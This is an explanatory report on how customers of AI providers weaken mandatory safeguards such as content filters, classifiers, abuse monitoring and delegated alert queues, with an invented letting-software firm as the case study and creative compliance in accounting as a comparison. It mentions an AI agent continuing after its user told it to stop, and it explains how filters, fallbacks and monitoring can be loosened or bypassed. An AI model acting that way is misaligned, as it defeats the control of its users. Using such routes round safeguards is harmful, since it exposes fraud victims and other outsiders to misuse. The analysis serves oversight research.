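# How mandatory safeguards set by AI providers get hollowed out by their customers

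## AI providers, their customers and the safeguards between them

AI providers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build large AI models and sell access to them. The organisations that buy this access are their customers. Most customers' software sends text to the model over the internet and gets text back, so they never hold a copy of the model, and they pay by the amount of text. Some customers use the model internally, for example to write code or summarise contracts, and others build products on it to sell.

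A safeguard is any measure a provider takes to try to prevent, detect or respond to harmful use or behaviour of its model, from a written list of forbidden uses to software that scans every request. Some safeguards are optional, but customers must accept the mandatory ones as a condition of using the model. A provider can make a customer agree to monitoring, though, without making anyone who works there read the results. A mandatory safeguard can therefore be hollowed out, meaning that it stays formally in place while the protection it gives falls. This is hard to spot from outside because all the settings are still correct.

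### One request, from end user to model

Fernhill, an invented software firm, sells a writing assistant to letting agents, who manage rented flats for landlords. An agent asks it to draft a reminder to the tenant in flat 4, who is two weeks behind on rent. The agent is the end user and sees only a text box and then a letter. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users know best what they will do with the output, and so what happens if it is wrong, but may not know about limitations that people further back in the chain have already found.

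The request goes first to Fernhill's application. The application adds standing instructions about tone and limits (the "system prompt"), fetches the tenant's payment record from a database, and sends all of this on with a secret key that identifies Fernhill as the paying account. Fernhill knows who the agent is, writes the instructions and decides what to log in its own systems, but it cannot see how the model works inside. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, treat this as normal for such systems, where each party can usually see and control only the parts it manages and typically nobody sees them all. Their constructed example is a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes of feeling overwhelmed, a database adds recent messages about deadlines, a third-party tool classifies the case as a crisis, and a passing complaint ends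 up on file as a formal report. This can happen without any single component malfunctioning.

The next company in the chain may be a cloud platform. Many customers rent models through the company that rents them servers, and their choice of company can determine who reviews a suspicious prompt, even when the prompt and the model are the same. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from several providers through a service called Bedrock. It runs them in accounts that the providers cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. If a provider requires that a human be able to review traffic to its models, AWS does the reviewing and does not pass the content to the provider, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Microsoft's equivalent service is called Foundry. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says that Anthropic itself operates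 the Claude service there and reviews what its safety systems flag.

Finally, the provider's model writes the letter. The provider controls the model's training and the automatic checks around it. When the provider handles the traffic itself, it sees the text and the account that sent it, which is Fernhill's. It normally won't know which letting agent was typing unless Fernhill passes that on.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls an organisation upstream of another if it supplies something that makes the other's AI work possible, and calls the other downstream. The paper uses more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations and other actors. It warns that responsibility and liability fragment when many organisations produce a system jointly, but it offers this as a reason for drawing the map and does not measure it. EU law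 tries to assign responsibility by role. The EU's AI Act distinguishes between providers of general-purpose models, providers of systems built on those models, and deployers who use those systems (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Fernhill would be a system provider and the letting agency a deployer. The reasoning is that model providers have more expertise and resources, while those downstream better understand the setting. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that placing every duty on one party would make that party liable for things it can neither know nor control.

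### The kinds of safeguard

A usage policy lists what customers and their users may not do with a model, but it has no effect unless the provider enforces it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company enforces its policy by issuing warnings and, in severe cases, closing accounts.

Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for malicious code or fraudulent content. These trained refusals are part of the model, so they are present wherever a customer uses it.

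Real-time classifiers are separate models that check the main model's input and output as it runs. If one detects a likely attempt to produce spam, Anthropic's system can add instructions that steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. Classifiers tend to be specialised. Anthropic deliberately aimed the stricter set it introduced with Claude Opus 4 only at help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also conceded that these classifiers might sometimes block legitimate questions and would need continual refinement. Customers who rent a model usually get some filters like these by default. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) contrasts these customers with developers who build on openly released models and have to find and fit their own filters.

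Cross-request monitoring automatically analyzes many requests together to find misuse that no single request reveals. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes problems that a check on one interaction can miss, such as repeated probing of the safeguards, coordination between accounts, and a threat presented as routine research. It also gives the example of an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own) that continues after its user has told it to stop. One of Anthropic's techniques is to summarize each interaction and then look across an account's summaries for signs of trouble. All of this monitoring requires someone to keep the text for a while.

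When an automated system flags something, a person reviews it and can confirm real misuse or clear a false alarm, which is important when the penalty is losing access. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* allows only a small set of approved reviewers to read the conversations that Anthropic itself stores from its most capable models, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

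Identity checks establish who holds an account. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS all tie requests to an authenticated account, in varying depth, and distinguishes this from the fuller "know your customer" checks that banks must make. The account holder is the customer, so these checks don't establish whether the customer knows its own users.

These measures differ in how much they need from the customer. A trained refusal or a classifier that blocks an answer works within the request and requires no action from Fernhill. Cross-request monitoring needs stored text, and a flag helps only if someone reads it and acts on it. For the letting agents, a usage policy depends largely on Fernhill telling them about it and dropping those who ignore it. François and colleagues write that the builders of AI applications are often the final link in turning safety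 policy into practice. They were discussing open models, but the point also applies to any safeguard that ends with a task for the customer.

### Zero data retention

Zero data retention means that the provider does not keep prompts and outputs after handling a request. Under OpenAI's ordinary terms, logs for abuse monitoring may contain customers' content, and OpenAI holds them for up to 30 days. A customer needs approval to have its content left out, and it also becomes responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies, which moves some of the work of prevention from OpenAI to the customer. Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines zero data retention as storing no prompts or responses once the company has returned the answer.

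Despite its name, the arrangement allows providers to keep some data. Anthropic may still keep material where the law requires it, and may hold flagged conversations for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. The arrangement does not cover features that need storage, such as uploaded files and large batches of queued jobs, and Anthropic does not stop customers from using them.

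Under zero data retention, classifiers still examine each request as it passes, but the provider loses the record across requests and with it most of its ability to see a pattern. Customers have respectable reasons for wanting this. A law firm holds privileged documents, a bank holds information that could move a share price, and strict rules govern who may read either. A customer that is granted zero data retention has not hollowed out a safeguard, because the provider has knowingly agreed to see less. The harder cases arise when the provider withholds that agreement, as Anthropic did in June 2026 for its most capable models, or when it hands part of the monitoring to the customer. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's system for handing over part of the monitoring, was in public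 beta by late November 2026.

### Why a provider polices a paying customer

AI providers impose monitoring even on a bank or a hospital in good standing, mainly because the victims of misuse are often outsiders. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent letter, or whose employer's network goes down in a cyberattack, has no contract with the provider or the customer and no say in how either configures the system. A customer that considers only its own losses will tend to adopt less protection than these people need, and a rule that binds every customer is one way to correct this.

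Customers can also be victims of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, some of the misuse the company saw in 2026 involved business customers' stolen or misappropriated credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. The thief looks like the customer, so the customer's trustworthiness offers no protection. Anthropic gives no figures and was announcing a monitoring product at the time, so its statement establishes that such thefts happen but gives little indication of how often. The model is another source of risk, since an agent can do damage that neither the customer nor a thief intended.

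Another argument, made in *Regulating AI Agents*, is that it is more efficient to handle some risks once, at the level of the model, than to require every downstream developer to build an overlapping safeguard. This argument holds well for blocking prohibited content, but less well where only the customer has the knowledge needed to tell misuse from ordinary work.

### How Fernhill ends up with little protection

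Suppose that Fernhill keeps every mandatory safeguard on. Automated monitoring covers its traffic and sends alerts to Fernhill's own staff. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works this way, and customers in regulated industries asked for it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says "the alert queue is now yours to staff." Fernhill gives the job to an engineer, but when the engineer changes teams in March, nobody takes over the queue.

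In May a thief gets hold of Fernhill's access key and uses the model to write letters telling tenants to pay their rent into a new account. Fernhill often sends letters about bank details, so no single request looks wrong, and the classifiers for weapons have nothing to find. The overall pattern of traffic does look wrong, and on the second day the monitoring system flags a probable stolen credential, but nobody reads the alert for five weeks. By the time a tenant's complaint reaches Fernhill, its own logs have gone too, because it keeps them for only a week to save on storage. (Anthropic recommends at least 30 days for Claude on Foundry, but does not require it.) An auditor who asked in April would have been told, correctly, that monitoring was on.

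AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that customers are responsible for what their end users put in and get out. If AWS detects a possible violation, it may send questions to the email address on the account, and it may suspend a customer who does not reply. This gives customers a reason to respond, at least when AWS learns of the problem, but the process depends heavily on someone checking that mailbox.

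Fernhill's case is an example of hollowing out, which resembles three other kinds of failure. The first is an open breach of the terms, such as knowingly selling access for a forbidden purpose. Fernhill did not do this, and the provider would struggle to name a clause it broke. The second is an attack by an end user who tries to get past safeguards that both the customer and the provider want to work. The thief was an attacker, but the monitoring detected the thief within two days, and the loss came from Fernhill's failure to respond. The third is a safeguard that never worked, so there was no protection to lose. A rough test is to check how the same safeguard performs at other customers. If a classifier misses the same fraud at every customer, the classifier is at fault. Fernhill's arrangements are at fault if the alert that lay unread there would have ended the theft within hours at a firm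 with staff monitoring its alert queue. The test is less clear if hardly any customers staff the queue, because a provider that could have foreseen this has arguably designed a safeguard that does not work.

None of this requires bad intent, so it fits poorly with the usual ways of thinking about security. Ansari reviewed twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use and judged that fifteen already rely on technology in commercial production. The paper distinguishes adversarial customers from adversarial end users, and concludes that this readiness holds only when the customer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. The ratings are one researcher's reading of documents, mostly the vendors' own, and a second rater checked seven of the twenty. The distinction is useful regardless of the scores, but Fernhill fits neither the adversarial nor the cooperative description of a customer,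 because it is not fighting the safeguard and is hardly cooperating with it.

Mandatory safeguards may protect people, or they may mainly produce the minimum configuration that counts as compliance. The answer may well differ from one safeguard to the next, since a trained refusal works as well at Fernhill as anywhere else, while an alert is only as useful as the response to it. Even a negligent customer with the weapons classifiers running is safer than one with no safeguards at all. But when everybody believes a mandate is working, that belief can lead banks, regulators and the provider itself to stop checking, and the tenants would then have been better off without it.

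## Who can change which safeguard

A provider could describe almost every safeguard around Fernhill's letters as mandatory, but customers can change some more freely than others. No customer can change a fixed safeguard, such as a block on child sexual abuse material. An adjustable safeguard is on by default, but the customer may lower it without asking anyone. For an exemptable safeguard, the customer needs the provider's approval to relax it. The provider also requires a delegated safeguard, but the customer runs part of it, as Fernhill was supposed to do when its engineer had the alert queue.

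These classes describe settings, and one product can have settings from several classes. A safeguard's class can also depend on the model or the customer's contract, and it can change over time because providers keep revising their rules. For example, Anthropic added models to its list of those with stricter data rules in June, August and November 2026, according to its *Covered Models*.

### Content filters

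Microsoft Foundry checks prompts and answers for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and grades what it finds as safe, low, medium or high in severity. By default it blocks anything graded medium or high, and Microsoft still listed that default in June 2026. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters* (December 2025), any customer can make the filter stricter, or loosen it until it blocks only high-severity content. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn a category off or to have the filter label content without blocking it.

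Many customers cannot apply for that approval. In December 2025 Microsoft took applications only from "managed customers" and was not admitting new ones. In June 2026 it still accepted applications only from customers that had a Microsoft account team or were in an eligible programme. In practice, a small firm like Fernhill cannot change even the part of the filter that is open to exemption.

Customers without approval cannot delete the controls for these four categories, but they can override each one with a different configuration (Microsoft, May 2026). The resulting control may be weaker than the one Microsoft supplied.

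Customers can also easily weaken the filter by mistake. A threshold of "high" lets low and medium content through, but Microsoft's June 2026 overview labels High "Most restrictive" and Low "Least restrictive", the reverse of what the settings do according to the December table. A cautious customer who followed the labels would choose High and weaken the filter.

Settings can also override one another. If a customer builds an agent in Foundry and gives it its own filters, they replace the underlying model's filters entirely. In Microsoft's example, the agent's filters check what the user types and the agent's final answer, but aren't set to check what the agent sends to its tools or gets back. Developers can also override a model's configuration by naming a different one in an individual request. An auditor who looked only at the model's settings could miss all of this. Microsoft (May 2026)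 does let a customer's administrators bind its developers by mandating minimum controls across their deployments.

In December 2025, Foundry's filter for jailbreaks (attempts by a user to get the model to break its rules) was on by default, but any customer could turn it off. A related filter, for malicious instructions hidden in documents the model reads, was off by default.

By contrast, all five filters in Google's Gemini API are off for Gemini 2.5 and later models unless the customer turns them on, according to Google's *Safety settings* (27 October 2026). Developers use this API to reach Google's models directly, and its filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreaks. Google leaves them off because it considers the model safe enough without them for most uses. Google Cloud, its platform for businesses, has the same default for its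 four filters, according to Google's *Safety and content filters* (June 2026). Filters that are off by default are optional, so they fall outside all four classes.

A 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* told customers to lower the filter settings only if necessary, and warned that Google might review applications with less restrictive settings. That warning has little effect when the filters are off by default, because no setting is less restrictive than off.

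Google keeps a narrower set of safeguards fixed. The Gemini API always blocks content that endangers children, and customers cannot configure Google Cloud's filters for child sexual abuse material and personal data. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* (June 2026), written for app developers, also lists cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms that all Gemini models permanently protect against.

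None of this shows that Gemini lets more harm through than a model on Foundry, because Google relies more on the model's own training and the two companies' filter settings measure different things. Microsoft's settings are based on how severe the content is, while the Gemini API's are based on how likely it is to be unsafe. Google acknowledges that content with a low probability of being unsafe can still be severe.

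Anthropic gives customers no threshold to set on the real-time classifiers around its most capable models, and the classifiers apply to all traffic (24 November 2026). They also apply when the model runs on another company's platform. AWS (June 2026) gives an example in which a request to Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock comes back empty, with "cyber" as the refusal category. Customers can choose whether to use AWS's own filters, called Bedrock Guardrails (AWS, *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, May 2026). They also choose what the filters do with harmful content, such as blocking it or masking part of it (AWS, *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, April 2026).

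### The customer's own instructions

A customer can change what the model does by rewriting the system prompt, without touching any filter. Fernhill might tell the model to be firm about arrears, or to decline anything unrelated to tenancies. Google describes its filters, by contrast, as a barrier that doesn't directly influence the model's behaviour.

In an example from Google's documentation, the system prompt tells the model to be as mean as possible, and the user asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The customer has set all four filters to their strictest level, and the harassment filter blocks the answer after rating it medium for both probability and severity. By Google's definitions of the thresholds, the answer would have gone through if the customer had set that filter to block only high scores or had turned it off. The effect of a system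 prompt therefore depends partly on a filter setting that the same customer controls.

Google applies its permanent protections to every prompt and response, whatever the system prompt contains. Trained refusals are harder to classify. No setting turns them off, but they are tendencies in the model with no published levels, and a customer's instructions may well shift them slightly.

### Abuse monitoring

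With abuse monitoring, the customer's contract can matter more than any setting.

Google is the best example. On the Gemini API, it keeps prompts and outputs for 55 days, and employees may read what its systems flag, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring* (February 2026). The published policy includes no way to opt out. On Google Cloud, Google may store prompts to most Gemini models for up to 90 days, but only if its classifiers detect something suspicious. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a different contract from the standard online terms, are exempt from that logging by default, according to Google (23 November 2026). So a start-up on the Gemini API can't opt out of logging, while a company with the right Google Cloud contract is exempt without having to apply.

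Google has a separate rule for a version of Gemini 4 Argon labelled "Cyber Permissive", a name that suggests it allows more security work. Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days inside the customer's own environment and analyse them automatically. Customers with a master agreement are again exempt from human review by default.

The rules are stricter for certain models that Google resells. Google logs every prompt and response for Anthropic's Claude Fable models and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna, and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. A customer can avoid this only if the model's provider offers zero data retention and approves the project.

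Microsoft can exempt customers from part of its monitoring. Automated systems, including other AI models, review samples of suspicious traffic, and employees look at some of them. For approved customers, Microsoft does not store samples or have employees review them, although automated review may continue, according to Microsoft (May 2026). If the automated review then finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again. After confirming abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem (Microsoft, July 2025).

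On Bedrock, AWS decides when to run automated abuse detection, and it stores inputs and outputs for certain models, including OpenAI's (AWS, June 2026). On OpenAI's own API, customers can be exempted from the 30-day abuse logs.

Anthropic requires at least 30 days' retention for its Covered Models, which include Claude Fable 5.2, on every platform that offers them. But as of 24 November 2026, eligible customers could use zero data retention with the Fable models for their own internal business applications. Anthropic describes this as a temporary step towards Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which the customer can hold the data. Retention is therefore exemptable for these customers now, and Anthropic intends to make it delegated. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August 2026, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

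| Service | Safeguard | What the customer can change | Class | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | Filters for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm | The threshold; turning them off needs approval | Adjustable, then exemptable | Microsoft, December 2025 |
| Microsoft Foundry | Jailbreak filter | Can turn it off | Adjustable | Microsoft, December 2025 |
| Microsoft Foundry | Storage and human review of suspicious traffic | Can avoid both with approval | Exemptable | Microsoft, May 2026 |
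| Gemini API | Five content filters, off by default | Can turn them on | Optional | Google, October 2026 |
| Gemini API | Protection against core harms, such as endangering children | Nothing | Fixed | Google, October 2026 |
| Gemini API | 55-day retention with possible human review | No published opt-out | Fixed | Google, February 2026 |
| Google Cloud, Gemini models | Filters for child sexual abuse material and personal data | Nothing | Fixed | Google, June 2026 |
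| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | Logging of suspicious prompts | Master agreement brings exemption by default | Set by contract | Google, November 2026 |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and listed GPT models | 30-day logging of all traffic | Can opt out if the model's provider approves | Exemptable | Google, November 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Bedrock Guardrails | Whether to use them, and what they do | Optional | AWS, May 2026 |
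| Amazon Bedrock | Automated abuse detection | AWS decides when to run it | Fixed | AWS, June 2026 |
| OpenAI API | Abuse logs held for up to 30 days | Can keep content out with approval | Exemptable | OpenAI, 2026 |
| Anthropic Covered Models | Real-time classifiers | No threshold to set | Fixed, outside special access programmes | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Anthropic Covered Models | 30-day retention | Temporary zero retention, if eligible | Exemptable | Anthropic, November 2026 |
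| Anthropic Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Misuse detection with alerts | Where the data sits, and who reviews alerts | Delegated | Anthropic, September 2026 |

Providers' mandatory content protections mostly cover extreme harms, such as child abuse, weapons and cyberattacks. These lists include no mandatory filter specifically for ordinary fraud, such as the letters telling Fernhill's tenants to pay into a thief's bank account. Monitoring is the main way to catch such fraud, but some customers can get exemptions from it and others do part of the monitoring themselves.

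### Three questions to ask of any safeguard

Whatever a provider calls a safeguard, control over it depends on whether the customer can turn it off, lower its sensitivity, or decide what happens after it is triggered.

Without special approval, a customer can lower the sensitivity of Foundry's violence filter but cannot turn the filter off or keep it from blocking what it detects. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* (April 2026), a request goes through unfiltered if the filtering system is down or too slow, though no setting shows this. The response then carries an error message, which Microsoft advises customers to check for. Whether the application withholds the unfiltered text depends on how the customer wrote it.

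Customers have less control over Anthropic's classifiers. They cannot turn them off or set their threshold, but their software decides what to do after a refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* (autumn 2026) describes how an application can send a refused request to another Claude model, which will usually answer it. Anthropic limits which models can be substituted automatically. In June 2026, documentation from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, listed Claude Opus 4.8 as the only permitted substitute for Fable 5. If the substitute also declines, the refusal stands. Allowing a fallback makes sense if the danger lies mainly in what the stronger model could add, and the provider still chooses which models may replace it.

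Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is a harder case, because customers cannot switch the monitoring off but have almost complete control over what happens afterwards. The Stack reported that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Anthropic operates the detection, and its announcement of 1 September 2026 offers customers no control over what counts as suspicious. The detection may also work well. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it helps to spot misuse spread across many requests.

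The alerts, however, go to the customer. Anthropic does not require any of its own employees to review them, and *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes customers investigating them internally. One customer quoted in the announcement welcomes having "control of what's done after something that might exceed a safeguard is detected". This may well be the best arrangement for a bank whose staff have clearance to read confidential files, and a conscientious security team could judge an alert better than an outsider who doesn't know the business. But if nobody at the customer reads the alert, even perfect detection doesn't stop the thief. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe customers reporting back on what they did.

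A provider's claim that a safeguard is impossible to disable means only that no one can turn it off. The safeguard can still be ineffective. Fernhill could have made the same claim about its monitoring throughout the five weeks in which nobody read the alert.

### How often customers change the defaults

The documentation from Microsoft, Google, AWS and Anthropic contains no figures on how many customers change a default, in which direction or why. This is a serious gap, because the claim that customers hollow out safeguards depends heavily on how they use the settings they are allowed to change.

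How much the default settings matter depends on how many customers change them, which the published settings don't show. If nearly all customers keep the defaults, Foundry's medium threshold is close to fixed in practice, and Google's decision to leave its filters off by default matters far more than anything customers decide. If many customers lower their settings as soon as a filter gets in the way, the defaults protect few people, and the lowest setting available without approval matters more.

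Ansari's survey of governance mechanisms rates whether the technology is available, not what settings customers use, so it does not settle who can change which safeguard.

A count of changed settings would include some reasonable changes. Google gives the example of a video game developer who allows more dangerous content in dialogue, and a novelist's writing tool might need the same. The share of requests sent under changed settings would be more informative than the share of customers who changed them, since one large company on a lax setting can send more requests than thousands of small ones on the default. The best evidence would treat each category separately and compare harm before and after each change.

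Microsoft and Google are well placed to at least count how often customers weaken safeguards, because they either store customers' filter settings or receive them with each request. Until one of them publishes that count, claims that customers do this routinely or hardly ever have to rest on incentives and individual cases.

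## Creative compliance in tax and accounting

Tax and accounting provide a much longer record than AI of how people respond to rules they don't want to follow. British financial firms once paid part of their staff's salaries in shares, because employers owed no national insurance (a payroll tax) on shares. The government then extended the tax to payments in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. Firms switched to fine wine, which wasn't traded on a recognised exchange but which staff could also sell immediately for cash.

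*When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001), by the legal researcher Doreen McBarnet, uses this episode to illustrate creative compliance, arranging one's affairs to satisfy the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. McBarnet developed the idea with Christopher Whelan. Their 1991 article *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* connects it to formalism, the habit of applying a rule to a transaction's legal form and ignoring what the transaction does.

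### Evasion, allowances and carelessness

A firm that pays bonuses in wine to avoid tax can describe the arrangement openly and claim to have obeyed the law, whereas a trader who hides cash from the tax office has broken the law and relies on not being caught. Often nobody contests the firm's claim. If a court does reject it, the firm owes the tax but usually escapes the penalties and stigma of fraud, which is much of the arrangement's appeal.

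Honest use of an allowance is different again. A government that exempts pension contributions from tax wants people to save for old age, so someone who saves more because of the exemption is doing what the government hoped. No government was trying to encourage employers to hand out wine. People disagree about where these lines fall. Cornut St-Pierre (2019) points out in *Investigating Legal Consciousness through the Technical Work of Elite Lawyers* that some see tax avoidance as ordinary planning and others lump it together with fraud.

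Creative compliance also takes effort from people who look for ways to use the law to their advantage and have the money or know-how to do so. Fernhill's paper compliance came from carelessness, as nobody there planned to leave the alerts unread. The tenants lose the same money either way, but the remedies differ. A reminder might be enough for a forgetful firm, but a firm that has designed its way around a rule will look for loopholes in the next version.

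The definition is hard to apply when people disagree about what a rule is for, because accusing someone of defeating the rule's purpose is then partly a claim about what the purpose should be. According to *Constructing Compliance*, even the research on how people respond to rules tends to assume that everyone agrees on a rule's core meaning and that doubt arises only at the edges. Such disagreement hardly matters for the wine bonuses, but it could matter for AI monitoring, where a provider and a bank may have quite different ideas about what the monitoring should achieve.

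### How a rule becomes a recipe

British company law made a parent company include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its accounts, so that investors could see everything the company controlled. Control is hard to observe directly, so the Companies Act 1985 needed a test. Company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled who sat on B's board. These facts were stand-ins for control, chosen because they usually accompany it and are easy to check. (The EU's AI Act uses a stand-in too, when it treats the computation spent on training a model as a sign of the risk it poses.)

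Advisers then designed companies around the stand-ins. In one simple version, B issued two classes of shares in equal amounts, one to A and the other to A's bank. Each owned exactly half of B and appointed exactly half its directors, but A won every vote because its directors had two votes for every one held by the bank's. B could then borrow heavily without the debt appearing in A's accounts. Accountants called such companies orphan subsidiaries, and McBarnet reports that household-name companies routinely used them in the 1980s.

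Parliament responded in 1989 with a broader definition based on whether one company actually exercised dominance over another. It refused to define the words further because it did not want to give advisers more wording to exploit. Advisers still got around the definition by having two companies set up a joint venture, each holding half, and claim that neither actually exercised control. The venture's debts then appeared in neither company's accounts.

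A win in court for the authorities can also give advisers arguments for later avoidance. In 1981 the British authorities successfully prosecuted directors of a company called Argyll, who had included in its group accounts a business that they said they effectively controlled but had not yet fully acquired. The government then stated that companies must keep strictly to the legal definitions. Advisers later cited the case and the statement to justify leaving orphan subsidiaries out of group accounts, since these did not meet the definition either.

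Stand-ins are reasonable because a rule that said only "report what you control" would leave honest accountants unsure what to report. They become a problem when the people under the rule can easily change the stand-in without changing what it stands for.

### Enron and the 3% test

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. It made heavy use of special purpose entities, which are separate firms set up for a narrow task such as holding one investment. Enron could keep such an entity's debts off its own balance sheet if the entity really belonged to someone else. Accountants judged this by whether an independent owner controlled the entity and had contributed equity of at least 3% of its assets, which had to stay at risk throughout. Staff at the US securities regulator regarded 3% as a minimum and thought the right level depended on the circumstances.

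A committee of Enron's board examined how the company had used the test. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), in *Report of Investigation*, describe an entity called Chewco, which Enron set up in 1997 to buy out a pension fund's $383 million share in a joint investment partnership. Chewco's money came from three places:

- a $240 million bank loan that Enron guaranteed
- a $132 million advance from the partnership itself
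- $11.5 million of equity, almost exactly 3% of the total

No outside investor could be found for the equity, so Barclays Bank lent $11.4 million of it. The loans were labelled "certificates" in the paperwork and the interest "yield", so that Barclays could treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity. But Barclays required $6.6 million in cash as security, so even if the loans counted as equity, no more than $4.9 million was at risk, or about 1.3% of Chewco's capital.

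Chewco therefore failed the test, which makes it a poor example of creative compliance despite the inventive labels. The committee could not establish why it failed, because several of the main participants declined to explain. The cause may have been carelessness, bad judgement or employees' self-interest. When Enron corrected its accounts in 2001, its reported 1997 debt rose by $711 million and its 1997 profit fell from $105 million to $77 million.

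The Raptors, four entities that Enron used from 2000, come closer to the concept. LJM2, a partnership run by Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, put $30 million into the first, Talon. Enron supplied nearly everything else, mainly its own shares and rights to receive more of them. Talon then "hedged" Enron's investments by promising to cover any losses on them.

But there was an unwritten understanding that Talon would not start hedging until LJM2 had received at least $41 million. Enron provided this money by buying an option from Talon that would pay out only if Enron's own share price fell well below its level at the time. Talon then paid LJM2 $41 million, which covered its original $30 million stake plus $11 million. The payment was classed as a return *on* the investment, like a dividend, so the original $30 million still counted as equity at risk.

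The hedges moved losses out of Enron's reported results, but they could not remove the risk, because Talon would have to pay Enron mostly with Enron's own shares. Notes from a board committee meeting in May 2000 record that the structure "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility". In the second half of 2000, the Raptors accounted for $532 million of Enron's $650 million in reported pre-tax earnings. The hedges failed when the investments and Enron's shares fell together.

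Even the Raptors may not have satisfied the rules. Powers and colleagues note that accountants normally required an outside owner to bear the first losses, and LJM2 did not. Enron and Fastow also dated a later batch of deals 3 August 2000, although documents suggest that they agreed many of them only in mid-September. One of the hedged shares had been at its all-time high on 3 August, and the earlier date let Enron offset nearly $75 million of losses on it. The committee found no direct evidence of why they picked that date. Creative compliance and falsification can evidently occur in the same deal, so labelling a whole company as an example of one or the other is risky.

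### Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

Banks often borrow for a few days by handing over securities in return for cash and agreeing to buy them back. Accountants treat this deal, called a "repo", as a loan, so both the securities and the debt appear on the borrower's balance sheet. From about 2001 the investment bank Lehman Brothers also used a variant in which it handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash. Lehman used this larger margin to justify recording the deal as a sale. The court-appointed examiner found it otherwise nearly identical to an ordinary repo (*Report of Examiner Anton R. Valukas*).

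Lehman did this to reduce its reported net leverage, a measure of how much a bank owns for each dollar of its shareholders' money. Analysts and rating agencies were watching this figure closely by late 2007. In the examiner's simplified example, a bank has $800 billion of assets, $350 billion of which the calculation leaves out, and $27 billion of shareholders' money. Its net leverage is therefore 450 divided by 27, or 16.7. If the bank "sells" $50 billion of securities for a week and uses the cash to pay off other debts, the figure falls to 400 divided by 27, or 14.8. A few days into the new quarter, the bank borrows again and buys the securities back, and its net leverage returns to 16.7.

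Lehman did this on a similar scale before it failed in September 2008. Its own limit on these deals was $25 billion at the start of that year.

| End of quarter | Repo 105 deals outstanding | Net leverage reported | Net leverage without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

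The auditors' working papers described a change of 0.1 as enough to matter.

The evidence of Lehman's intent is unusually good. Repo 105 cost more than an ordinary repo, which Lehman could have arranged with the same securities and largely the same lenders. Lehman used it much more at the end of each quarter. In February 2008, a manager who needed to move another $2 billion off the balance sheet wrote, "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it." Lehman could not find an American law firm willing to confirm that the transactions were true sales under US law, so it obtained an opinion under English law and sent its American securities through its London business.

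Lehman also had internal rules that required it to keep some Repo 105 deals running all quarter and to limit the increase at quarter-end. A former financial controller said the rules were meant to ensure a legitimate business purpose. The examiner saw no reason for them except to avoid attention, and found that Lehman did not follow them.

Valukas did not decide whether Repo 105 met the accounting standard, because the case against Lehman's executives did not depend on the answer. Lehman had told investors that it treated all repos as loans, and had never disclosed the Repo 105 deals. A company can therefore mislead people even if it complies with the technical rule.

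### Precise rules or broad standards

A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, while "drive at a safe speed for the conditions" is a standard. Creative compliance seems to be an argument for standards, because a test that nobody has spelled out is hard to design around.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the work involved in writing and applying each. A rule usually takes more work to write, because its content has to be decided in advance. A standard such as "drive at a safe speed" takes more work to apply, because each driver has to guess what "safe" means and a court may have to decide afterwards. People are also more likely to comply with a law if they can easily find out what it requires. This favours rules for situations that come up often, because drafting one rule carefully saves thousands of guesses.

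David Weisbach's *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) adds that taxpayers can choose which situations come up. A tax rule that gets a rare transaction wrong would do little harm if the transaction stayed rare, but advisers who spot the mistake will make it common. Legislators then have to write detailed rules even for the strangest cases, whereas a standard can deal with them as they arise.

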